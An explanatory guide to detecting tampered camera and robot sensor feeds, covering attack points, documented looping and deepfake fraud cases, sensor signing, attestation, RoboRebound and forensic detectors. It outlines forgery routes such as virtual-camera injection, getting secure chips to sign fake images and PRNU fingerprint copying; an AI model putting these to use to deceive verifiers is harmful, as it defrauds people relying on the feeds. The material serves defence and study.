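# How to detect tampered video and sensor feeds with independent checks

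## Where a sensor feed can be altered, and what a check must establish

A sensor feed is the continuous stream of images or measurements that a camera, robot or other instrument sends to whoever relies on it. The verifier is the person or program that decides whether the feed is genuine, usually from a distance and often with no other view of the place. Much can depend on that decision, since cameras watch uranium enrichment plants, vaults that hold secret keys, electricity substations and the computers that draw lottery numbers (Valente and Cárdenas, *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, 2015). Banks also check new customers' identities over video, and remote operators rely on a robot's own measurements of where its limbs are.

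An attacker who can alter the feed can show any of these verifiers an empty corridor, a familiar face or an arm at rest. Detecting this is harder than checking a file for damage, because a feed can be wrong in several ways and can go wrong at many points between the scene and the screen.

### From the scene to the verifier

Take a camera that watches the corridor outside a vault, and a robot arm in the same building whose elbow stands at 42 degrees.

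Light from the corridor passes through the lens onto the image sensor, a grid of cells that turn light into electrical charge, and a converter turns the charges into numbers. There is no digital data to protect before that conversion. An attacker in the corridor could turn the camera towards another wall or put a photograph in front of it, and the camera would then accurately record the wrong scene. The arm's sensing element is an encoder, a small device that measures the angle of the joint. Someone who can open the joint can make the encoder measure from the wrong zero while leaving it in working order. An attacker who replaces the sensor in either machine controls the numbers from the moment they are produced.

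The numbers next reach the driver, the low-level software that fetches data from hardware and passes it to other programs. An attacker can substitute one source for another here. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* with a virtual camera, which is software that the operating system treats as a camera. On a robot, the firmware that runs the joint's electronics is in a similar position. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey that sorts 39 known attacks on humanoid robots into seven layers, puts firmware tampering and sensor spoofing at the hardware level.

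Application software then compresses the camera frame, timestamps it and sends it. An attacker who controls only that program can repeat an old frame, drop a frame or change the time. The joint angle travels through middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs, often a version of the Robot Operating System (ROS). Surve and colleagues list hijacked control and real-time manipulation of data among the attacks on this layer. A false angle inserted here can reach the robot's own motion planner as well as the distant verifier, so the arm may move in response to it.

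An attacker can read, delay, discard or replace data as it crosses the network, and has more time to alter data in storage. Valente and Cárdenas separate attacks on the live camera from attacks on footage already in the control centre's database, and protecting against the second kind also requires a secure record of what the verifier did at the time and a clock that the verifier can trust. An attacker may also reach the verifier's own computer, at the end of the path.

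A camera frame holds millions of values, with noise, shadows and compression marks that a forger has to get right. A joint angle such as 42 degrees is a single number with no such detail to inspect, so a verifier can only judge it against its earlier values, the other joints, or another view of the arm.

### Integrity, freshness and truth to the scene

A feed has integrity if nobody has altered the data since the sensor captured it. It has freshness if the sensor has just captured the data. It is true to the scene if it shows what is really in the place the verifier cares about.

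A feed can easily have some of integrity, freshness and truth to the scene without the others. Suppose a camera adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to a recording of an empty room. If an attacker plays that recording back a week later, the signature is still valid because the data is unaltered, so the feed has integrity but not freshness. If the attacker instead turns the camera to face an identical empty room next door, the feed has integrity and freshness but is not true to the scene. Software that brightens or recompresses a live picture breaks integrity in the strict sense, but the feed stays fresh and, for most purposes, true. This is common and innocent. A feed can also be false without an attacker. When the gears in a joint have slipped, the joint's encoder sends unaltered, up-to-date data that gives the wrong position for the hand.

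"The feed is authentic" is too vague a claim for any check to establish. Valente and Cárdenas point out, for example, that standard security mechanisms do not detect when someone moves a camera to point elsewhere.

### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker does with it

Whether a check works depends mostly on the attacker's reach, meaning the parts of the path that the attacker controls.

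| The attacker controls | What this allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Delaying, dropping or replacing data in transit | The sensor's keys, so a forged frame carries no valid signature |
| One application | Changing whatever passes through that program | Other programs, and any keys kept outside it |
| The whole device with its keys | Producing any frame and signing it as genuine | The physical scene, and sensors on other devices |
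| The sensor hardware | Setting the numbers at their origin, before any software runs | Other sensors that watch the same scene |
| The scene | Staging something for an honest sensor to record | The keys, the software and the network |

The rows are not ordered by the skill an attacker needs. Someone holding a photograph in front of the camera controls only the scene, but can still defeat a flawless signature scheme. What an attacker can alter also depends on who owns the equipment. When a bank verifies a customer by video, the camera and computer belong to the customer, so a dishonest customer controls the whole device from the start. Firc and colleagues point out that such an attacker doesn't need to break into a server or touch the network.

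Attacks also differ in where the false material comes from. A replay attack replaces the live feed with old genuine data. With video, people often call this looping, and a frozen picture is a loop one frame long. Splicing joins genuine pieces that do not belong together, for instance by cutting out two minutes or pasting a patch of the current picture onto an old one. Full synthesis generates the data from scratch, as when a program renders a face or computes a plausible series of joint angles.

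In an injection attack, the attacker inserts forged data into the feed after the sensor, and later stages treat it as sensor output. The term describes the route the data takes, so the data itself may be a replay, a splice or a synthesis. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing face-recognition systems against impostors, covers what an attacker presents to the lens. It does not cover injection through a virtual camera, as Firc and colleagues note, so a product can pass the standard's tests without being tested against this kind of attack.

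### Documented cases

The clearest examples of looped surveillance video are demonstrations by researchers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2013, Craig Heffner presented flaws that let a remote attacker take over network cameras from six manufacturers, including D-Link, Trendnet and Cisco. According to the talk's abstract, *Exploiting Network Surveillance Cameras Like a Hollywood Hacker* (Black Hat, 2013), thousands of these cameras were open to the internet, and banks, casinos, prisons and military sites were among the places that used them. With control of the whole device, Heffner froze the picture on the administrator's screen while the camera kept filming.

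Two years later, at the DEF CON hacker conference, Van Albert and Banks got the same result by controlling only the network (*Looping Surveillance Cameras through Live Editing of Network Streams*, 2015). Their equipment sat on the cable between the camera and the control room, passed the genuine feed through until they chose to switch, and then showed the guards looped footage. It cost about $500, according to the news agency AFP (*Heists go Hollywood with DefCon hacks*, 2015), and the attackers had to reach the cable. Sandia National Laboratories (2016), a US weapons laboratory, set up a project to reproduce the attack on three cameras and look for countermeasures.

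A lottery fraud that researchers often cite as a real-world parallel to these demonstrations is a weaker match than they suggest. In November 2010 Eddie Tipton, security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, entered the room in Iowa that held the computers for drawing winning numbers. The cameras there appeared to record only about one second in every minute. *How lottery insider allegedly fixed jackpots* (2015) reported prosecutors' allegation that Tipton had tampered with the camera system to hide the insertion of a USB drive. Valente and Cárdenas repeat that account as a reason to distrust camera footage.

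Later evidence weakened the claim that the cameras had been tampered with. According to the Houston Press, an employee of the association testified that the equipment had been "buggy" since its installation, and the association kept its quarterly camera recordings on disks in a colleague's basement. The USB theory then turned out to be wrong. Forgrave's *The Big Read* describes how investigators in Wisconsin found the rigging code in the number generator's own software, where it cut the possible draws to a few hundred on certain dates. Tipton accepted a plea agreement, so the fraud is not in doubt, but the camera tampering still is, because a faulty recorder and a sabotaged one would have left the same gaps and there was no independent evidence to tell them apart.

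The best-known forged video call was also less advanced than its reputation, because the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and afterwards sent $25.6 million to fraudsters in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, according to a police officer cited in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the Legislative Council in June 2024, states that the two sides did not interact during the call. The fraudster gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by text message.

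This was synthesized footage delivered as a replay, so it lacked freshness, and a single unexpected question might have exposed it. The same reply records the police advice to ask the other person to turn their head and watch for anything odd in the picture, which is a simple form of challenge. It may no longer work against programs that swap faces in real time.

Hong Kong police reported that the largest single fraud of the first nine months of 2025 cost the victim HK$145 million, after scammers used a deepfake to pose as an acquaintance and redirect transfers of virtual assets. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025) does not specify whether the deepfake was live video, a recording or a voice. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on humanoid robots as of August 2025, although they found weaknesses built into machines already in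 use.

Thieves can also cut a camera, which is simpler than forging its feed. In November 2026 a gang took a muscle car worth about $150,000 and a pickup truck from a custom car shop in Georgia. The owner told Viviani (2026), in *Thieves 'strategically cut' cameras for $150,000 car heist*, that they had cut the security cameras. Cutting a camera deceives nobody, and the dark feed warns anyone watching. Forgery is worthwhile when the attacker needs the verifier to stay calm or to do something, such as authorise a payment.

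### How to score a check

A check can miss a tampered feed or flag a genuine one, and a single accuracy figure can hide either mistake. The detection rate is the share of tampered feeds that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine feeds that it flags. Firc and colleagues ran 108 live video sessions, 72 with a face swap and 36 genuine. Their error rates imply that the system caught 70 of the 72 attacks, a detection rate of 97.2%, and rejected 4 of the 36 honest users, a false alarm rate of 11.1%. The overall accuracy of 94.4% hides the fact that the system rejected one in nine honest users. With only 36 genuine sessions, one more false alarm would have raised the false alarm rate by nearly three percentage points.

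Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Suppose three forged clips score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine clips score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three forgeries but also flags one genuine clip. A threshold of 0.65 flags no genuine clips but misses one forgery.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forged sample scores above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six clips make nine pairs of one forged and one genuine clip. The forged clip scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), which gives an AUC of 8/9, or about 0.89. In the experiment by Firc and colleagues, one detector reached a similar AUC of 0.878 while people sat still, and 0.988 when the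 same people made gestures on request. Across the 2,592 possible pairs of sessions, that increase means about 31 are in the wrong order instead of about 316.

A check with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable on a camera that runs all day. *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) compared video with the disturbances that moving people cause in Wi-Fi signals, and reported a detection rate of up to 98.8% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If a check with those rates gave a verdict every minute, it would raise about ten false alarms a week. If an attacker looped the feed for one minute that week, it would probably raise one real alarm as well. After a few months without an attack, guards may well stop responding. The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how often the check runs and how rare attacks are, and laboratory tests seldom reproduce either.

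### Four answers

Advocates of signing want the sensor to sign its data at capture, so that any later change shows. Advocates of passive detection argue that forgeries leave traces in the content, which a good enough detector can find without any change to the camera. Advocates of challenges, including Valente and Cárdenas, want the verifier to send an unpredictable signal through the physical scene and look for it in the feed, because this can expose a false feed even after an attacker has stolen the camera's keys. Advocates of an independent channel, including Lakshmanan and colleagues, want the verifier to compare the feed with a second source of evidence that the attacker does not control. They argue that many installed cameras cannot sign, that looped video of an empty corridor looks just like live video, and that challenges need a shared secret, which an attacker might steal.

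## Signing data at the sensor

The sensor signs its data with a secret key, and the verifier checks the signature instead of judging whether the picture looks real. Better image generators do not make this less secure, because even a flawless fake cannot be signed without the key.

Signing also protects honest people accused of forgery. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. A valid signature is positive evidence of where the data came from, whereas inspecting a picture's content can at best find no trace of tampering.

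### A private key and a counter that only goes up

Suppose the encoder in the robot arm's elbow contains a small secure chip. The chip holds a private key, which never leaves it, and the verifier holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The chip also holds a counter that rises by one with every measurement and that no command can lower. Each measurement then goes through four steps:

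1. The chip reads the angle, 42 degrees, directly from the sensing element.
2. It raises the counter from 1,070 to 1,071.
3. It joins its own identity, the counter and the angle into one message, and computes a hash of the message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the message changes.
4. It signs the hash with the private key and sends the message and signature together.

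The verifier accepts the message if the signature matches and the counter is higher than the last one accepted.

If a forger who controls the network changes 42 degrees to 90, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches, and the forger can't make a new one without the private key. The forger can instead resend a genuine message from yesterday, with the counter at 612. Its signature is still valid, but the verifier has already accepted 1,071 and rejects anything lower. Renumbering the old message as 1,072 breaks its signature. Deleting a message leaves a gap in the numbers, but a poor connection does too, so a gap is a reason to investigate and not proof of an attack. The method works equally well for a video frame, since the hash of several million pixel values is as short as the hash of one angle.

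The counter has to keep its value when the power is lost, or an attacker could restart the chip and make it reuse old numbers. The verifier also has to store the last number it accepted. A counter proves the order of the measurements but not when they were taken, so an attacker could delay every message by ten seconds and the data would still be genuine and correctly numbered. To rule this out, the verifier can send a random number that the chip must include in its next signed message, or the chip can include the time from a clock that the verifier trusts.

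Apple (2026) uses trusted time in Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The phone fetches a signed time token from Apple's server about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one. It fetches another after taking a photo, so the camera must have taken the photo between the two times. A 15-minute window is precise enough for a news photograph, but it would not protect a guard watching a vault from a loop of ten-minute-old video.

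### Secure boot and remote attestation

A signature shows which chip signed the data, but not whether the software that selected the data was trustworthy. Engineers address this with two techniques.

Secure boot checks software before it runs. When the device starts, code permanently stored in the hardware checks the manufacturer's signature on the first program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If an attacker has altered a stored program, the signature check fails and the device does not run it.

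Remote attestation lets a device prove to a verifier which software it runs. As the device starts, protected hardware records a hash of each program. The verifier sends a random number, and the hardware signs the hashes together with that number. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing hashes that were signed before the software was altered.

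Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that process data for iPhones, uses both secure boot and attestation. According to an Apple press release on Business Wire, secure boot ensures that the server's operating system is signed and verified. Apple's security team, quoted by 9to5Mac, says phones will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software, which outside researchers can inspect.

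Both techniques mainly cover what the device loaded at startup. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a program that is already running leaves the stored copy untouched, so the recorded hashes are still correct.

Many robots lack even the startup checks. Surve and colleagues found that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware and that manufacturers adopt secure boot inconsistently. They knew of no major public attack on a humanoid at the time. Soon afterwards, on 20 September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker wirelessly take complete control of two humanoid and two four-legged models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and stopped getting replies in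 July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, add that the attacker only had to be within Bluetooth range, and that the whole fleet shared one secret key. They still considered the G1 humanoid's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* described two more flaws that each allow full control of a G1 model, and nobody had verified which firmware versions fixed them. A distant verifier therefore cannot assume that the software between a robot's sensors and its radio has not been tampered with.

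### Capture credentials for cameras

The main standard for signed pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA file contains a signed record of where it came from and what has happened to it. The first entry is the capture credential, which the camera signs when it takes the picture. If someone later crops or brightens the picture in compatible software, the software adds a signed entry for the change. An innocent edit then appears in the file's history, whereas a signature over the original pixels alone would no longer verify.

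Anyone checking the file also needs to know that the key belongs to a real camera. Each camera therefore has a certificate, a signed statement in which the manufacturer or another authority vouches for the key.

Several camera makers offered these credentials by the end of 2026, but coverage was still narrow. Canon (2026) began a rollout for news organisations in May, starting with the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It issues the certificates and adds trusted timestamps. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who can now buy a licence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for these customers covered only still images, not video, as of December 2026. Google's Pixel phones also sign pictures. Apple chose its own design because it considers a C2PA record vulnerable at every point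 in the editing chain.

Canon, Sony and Apple built these systems mainly to certify individual photographs after the event, whereas a control room needs to check a continuous stream as it arrives. The same mathematics would work for a live feed, but the feed also needs a counter and tight time limits, which a photographer's certificate does not by itself provide.

### Why the place of signing matters

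A signature does not protect against anything that happens to the data before signing. Secure ROS 2, the protected version of the middleware that many robots use, checks the identity of programs, controls what they may send and encrypts their messages. This protection starts when a program hands over a message for sending. If a robot arm's software gives the elbow angle as 42 degrees when it is really 90, the network layer will authenticate the 42. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) reports that authenticated messages on a robot running Secure ROS 2 can carry false telemetry, meaning false measurements of the robot's own state.

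Camera data can also be altered between the sensor and the point of signing, though the distance is shorter. Software has to turn the sensor's raw numbers into a viewable picture by working out the full colour of each pixel from its neighbours, correcting for the lens and compressing the result. According to Apple, other manufacturers have therefore signed at the end of this processing, which lets an attacker insert false pixels on the way from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before it is signed.

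Three weeks before Apple published its design, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that an attacker who takes over a phone's operating system can get fake images signed. Buchanan attacked Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating that the C2PA's conformance programme currently defines. Android attestation reports things such as whether the phone's startup lock is in place and whether it has the latest security update, and taking control of the running phone changes neither. Buchanan had the phone's secure chip sign an AI-generated image without removing the key from the chip, and the image passed as an unedited photograph from the app. Buchanan also signed a fake video, which YouTube labelled as captured with a camera, though the label later disappeared.

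Apple signs the pixel values earlier, in the sensor itself. The sensor securely boots into a special mode in which its firmware cannot modify the pixel values, and it signs them immediately after capture. The operating system therefore receives only signed pixels. A separate secure processor signs the few pieces of data that originate elsewhere, such as the focal length, and these cannot alter the pixels. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

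According to the part of Apple's description quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, which turns it into a picture using software that experts can examine. Apple's signing service then signs the picture in place of the individual sensor, so that nobody can tell from two photographs whether the same phone took them.

This design changes the root of trust, the component that must be trustworthy for the rest of the check to be valid. A verifier no longer has to trust the phone's operating system, but must trust the sensor, Apple's cloud software and Apple's signing service. For a photographer in danger, anonymity may be worth that dependence. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that some developers objected to it because the promised anonymity depends on the same cloud. A factory verifying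 its own cameras doesn't need anonymity, so it could have each sensor sign under its own identity and verify the signatures itself.

### RoboRebound: two small trusted chips on each robot

Apple could design its own sensor. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest piece of trusted hardware that would help a group of cooperating robots, such as those that move goods around a warehouse. These robots plan their movements partly from the positions that others report, so one robot that reports a false position can mislead the rest.

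RoboRebound adds two chips to each robot. The sensor chip sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the actuator chip sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. The design assumes that an attacker may control the main computer completely but cannot replace the fixed programs on the two chips.

Each chip keeps a running fingerprint of everything that passes through it, called a hash chain. It starts at zero, and the value after entry *i* is

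h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ d<sub>i</sub>),

where d<sub>i</sub> is the new data, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Since every value depends on all the earlier ones, an attacker who changes, removes or reorders a single entry changes every later value. When the main computer asks, the chip vouches for the latest value with a message authentication code. This does the work of a signature but uses the same secret key for making and checking the code, which makes it cheap enough for a tiny processor.

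The main computer keeps the full log and regularly sends the latest part to nearby robots for an audit. An auditor recomputes the hash chains to confirm that the log is complete. It then feeds the recorded sensor readings and messages into its own copy of the control program and checks that the program produces the recorded motor commands. If everything matches, the auditor's actuator chip issues a token that is valid for a short time.

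A robot needs current tokens from one more auditor than the number of compromised robots the system must tolerate. If up to three robots may be compromised, it needs tokens from four auditors, so at least one comes from an honest robot. When a robot has too few tokens, its own actuator chip puts it into a safe mode, for instance by cutting power to the motors.

The sensor chip is essential because it prevents a compromised robot from inventing readings to excuse its behaviour, such as a strong wind from the right to explain a move to the left. To pass the audit, the robot has to act on the readings it really received.

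The protection depends on several assumptions. The chips' programs must have no exploitable bugs, and the attacker must lack the time and equipment to rewire the robot or extract a key. The second assumption is especially important because all the robots in a group share one master key, so extracting it from a single chip would endanger the whole group. The control program must always produce the same output from the same input, or the audit cannot work. Enough uncompromised robots must be within radio range. The sensors must also be free of tampering, because the chip authenticates whatever readings reach it, including false ones.

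Gandhi and colleagues tested the chips on a real wheeled robot. Each chip cost about €3.16. The sensor chip's program was 106 lines long and the actuator chip's was 145, short enough for a person to check line by line. The programs used at most 5.99% of the sensor chip's processing capacity and 17.28% of the actuator chip's.

The researchers tested the whole RoboRebound system only in simulation. In one run, 25 robots had to travel together to a destination. After 15 seconds, an attacker took over one of them and used it to broadcast false positions for the others. Without RoboRebound, the honest robots were still keeping away from the destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With it, the compromised robot began failing audits immediately and soon shut down, and the others finished roughly where they would have without an attack. No honest robot went into safe mode in any of the experiments.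 This was a single, fairly simple attack, which the researchers present as an illustration and not as proof of security.

RoboRebound limits how long a compromised robot can misbehave but does not prevent the misbehaviour. The simulated robots requested audits every four seconds, and their tokens have to last longer than that. Some warehouse robots move at 8 metres per second, so one could travel more than 32 metres before its chip was certain to stop it.

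The small chips also cannot handle video. The sensor chip's processor took 16.46 milliseconds to receive a two-kilobyte message, so a one-megabyte camera frame would take about eight seconds. The researchers acknowledge that sensors that produce a lot of data, such as laser scanners, would need more complex trusted chips, which would be harder to check for errors. Trusted signing hardware is already cheap for sensors that report only a joint angle.

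### Stolen keys, misused keys and revocation

An attacker who obtains a private key can sign anything. Manufacturers can make this harder by keeping the key inside a secure chip, and can limit the damage by giving every device a different key. Neither measure helps if the attacker can get the chip to sign a forgery, as Buchanan did. The best available defense is a chip that signs only what arrives directly from its own sensor. If that fails too, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, declaring it invalid.

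On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced firmware for its Z6III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, based on the C2PA standard. The company confirmed a fault eight days later. It suspended the service on 5 September without explaining the problem, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera could be made to sign pictures it had not taken. Horshack first obtained a valid credential for a photograph taken with a camera that was not enrolled in the service, and later for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera's software had passed the wrong data to a signing function that was working correctly, so no key had to be stolen. The Pixel phone had the same kind of failure.

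Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this did not fully solve the problem. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. More seriously, the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user turned that check on. When Horshack did so, the forged pictures failed. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one tool to turn the check on by default.

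Revocation also hurt honest customers. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of origin. Trusted timestamps can sometimes prevent this by letting a verifier keep accepting pictures from before the key was compromised. They would not have helped here because the fault was present from the first day. Apple's system can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, which would spare other customers if someone can identify the forgeries.

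Control room staff are better placed than newspaper readers to verify signed video because they know which cameras are theirs, keep their own list of the cameras' keys and can remove a key immediately. They also don't depend on strangers to configure checking tools correctly.

### A signed picture of a screen

A camera can also sign a photograph it takes of a fake picture. Developers raised this objection within days of Apple's announcement, according to InfoQ. Buchanan had predicted in August that a well-integrated Apple system would push attackers towards photographing screens.

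Sony uses a depth check to counter attackers who photograph a flat image on a screen. The check can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject. This makes the simplest trick harder, but it cannot rule out a staged scene with real objects or a camera that someone has moved. An attacker must at least reach the building to fool a camera fixed to its wall, whereas someone photographing a screen at home can try as many times as they like. Signing therefore gives stronger evidence when the verifier, rather than the person under suspicion, controls where the camera stands.

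### Devices that cannot sign

Most devices now in use have no signing hardware next to the sensor. Apple's mode works only on the main camera of two new phones. Gandhi and colleagues concede that their two small chips are much easier to add to a new robot than to an existing one. Some robots have a protected area in their main processor that could do the same job, but it is far more complex than the chips and gives an attacker more ways in.

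The owner of an older camera can attach a small signing device to its network cable. This would protect the feed from that point onwards. It would have stopped the attack that Van Albert and Banks demonstrated if the device sat between the camera and the point where they cut in. It would not have stopped Heffner, who controlled the camera itself, because the device would have signed the frozen picture.

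A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery as long as devices that cannot sign are common. A newspaper that rejected every unsigned picture would reject nearly everything it receives. But an organisation that owns all its cameras can refuse any unsigned frame once it has replaced those that cannot sign.

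## Inspecting the content for signs of forgery

Most of the video that people have to judge carries no signature. Passive detection can still check it because it relies only on the content of the recording. It needs no cooperation from the person filming and no prior arrangement, and it works on recordings that are years old. A bank can run a detector on the video calls it already receives, and an investigator can run one on a clip from a stranger's phone when it is too late to sign the data or send a challenge.

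A loop consists of genuine frames, so passive detection has nothing to find in it and is mainly a defence against splicing and synthesis.

### The noise fingerprint of an image sensor

Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel of an image sensor respond slightly too strongly or too weakly to light. The pattern of these errors, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), differs from sensor to sensor and stays the same for the life of the camera. Examiners use it to test whether a picture came from a particular camera.

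The examiner starts with pictures that the camera certainly took. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, used 20 for each phone. A noise filter produces a smooth version D of each picture, and subtracting this from the original leaves a residual R, which contains the fingerprint mixed with random noise. For every pixel, the examiner then estimates the fingerprint K by combining all the pictures:

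K = Σ(R<sub>i</sub> × D<sub>i</sub>) / Σ(D<sub>i</sub>²)

Suppose a pixel always reads 1% too high. Its residual is 1 when it should read 100, and 2 when it should read 200. The formula gives (1 × 100 + 2 × 200) / (100² + 200²) = 0.01, which is the 1% error. Real residuals also contain random noise, but the noise is positive about as often as negative, so it mostly cancels out over many pictures.

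To test a new picture, the examiner measures how well its residual correlates with the fingerprint. The score is the squared correlation at exact alignment, divided by the average squared correlation when the examiner shifts one against the other. An unrelated picture scores about 1. The usual threshold is 60. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) gives a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 and a detection rate of 97.6% at that threshold.

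Those rates do not hold for modern phones, whose software can add the same pattern to pictures from different devices. Apple's portrait mode does this, and *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found shared patterns in several Galaxy models. An examiner could then match a picture to the wrong person's phone. When Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, a match-score threshold of 60 did not separate right matches from wrong ones. They got better results by subtracting the picture's average score against other phones of the same model and software version. Each phone's own fingerprint therefore seems to survive under the shared pattern, but the examiner needs several similar phones to find it.

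Forgers can also copy a camera's fingerprint. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) showed in simulations that someone with access to a camera's published pictures can make an unrelated picture pass the fingerprint test with no visible change. But the copy stays statistically tied to the pictures it came from, and a second test that looks for this tie caught all 100 forgeries at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 99 of them at 1%. The second test requires the pictures that the forger probably used, and Geradts warns that thresholds from simulated sensors do not apply to real cases. Newer copying methods based on generative networks also weaken the tie.

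### Compression, light and pulse

In error level analysis, an examiner looks for parts of a picture that were compressed differently from the rest. A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and saves space by rounding the numbers that describe each block. Suppose it rounds to multiples of 5, so that 43 becomes 45. Saving the picture again in the same way leaves the 45 unchanged. A patch from another picture, rounded earlier to multiples of 7, might contain a 42, which now changes to 40. The examiner saves the suspect picture again at a known quality, subtracts the result from the original, and looks for blocks that changed more or less than the rest. *Face Verification and Forgery Detection for Ophthalmic Surgery Images* (2018) applied this method to medical photographs.

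*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) refines the method and describes it as strongest when the forger has combined material from different sources. A fully generated picture has only one compression history, so no block stands out. Later compression can also hide the evidence, and social networks and messaging services routinely compress what people upload. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) presents a stricter test based on the same rounding. It found every altered block when the picture had not been recompressed, but none when a second compression was stronger than the first.

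If one small lamp lights a scene, a line drawn in the picture from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that casts it must lead to the lamp. The lines for all the shadows must meet at one point, and a shadow whose line misses it suggests that someone has inserted an object. *Noise-Coded Illumination For Forensic And Photometric Video Analysis* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2012 to 2014 that used shadows, reflections and shading in this way. The check is easy to explain to a court, but it needs clear shadows, and there may be none under an overcast sky or in a corridor with many lamps.

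A detector can also check a face for a pulse. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes the skin's colour too slightly for a person to notice. The detector can average the colour of the cheeks and forehead in every frame and look for a regular rise and fall over time at a plausible heart rate, such as 1.2 cycles per second for 72 beats per minute. FakeCatcher, a 2020 detector that Firc and colleagues mention, relies on biological signals. Strong compression can erase these colour changes, and the method cannot help when nobody is in the picture.

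### Learned classifiers

Most current deepfake detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of clips, labelled as real or fake, to give fakes higher scores. Some score individual frames, perhaps 32 spread over a clip, and average the results. Others process several frames together, so they can also detect flicker or unnatural movement.

Developers do not have to specify which traces of forgery a neural network uses, so it can find traces that no person has noticed. But it may also learn accidental features of the training clips that have nothing to do with forgery. Many detectors still learn from FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection that consists mostly of altered faces in otherwise real video.

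### Accuracy on new generators

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material in real circulation. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing original sources and looking for known signs of manipulation, and they left out anything they could not decide on. The team leader reviewed a sample of the videos and disagreed with the original label in 6.6% of cases.

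Three open-source video detectors averaged an AUC of 0.93 on the datasets in their original publications but only 0.55, barely better than guessing, on the new collection. (The paper's abstract gives the drop for video as 50%, but a fall from 0.93 to 0.55 is 41%.) The best of the three, GenConViT, fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and the best commercial detector reached 0.79. People tend to submit clips that puzzle them, so this collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes.

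Retraining GenConViT on 60% of the collection raised its AUC on the rest to 0.82. Even after retraining, the detectors' accuracy was about 35% lower on videos where the forger had changed something other than a face. That is a serious weakness for surveillance, where a forger is more likely to remove a person or close a door than to swap a face. Chandra and colleagues also excluded all videos without realistic faces, so their results don't cover footage of empty corridors.

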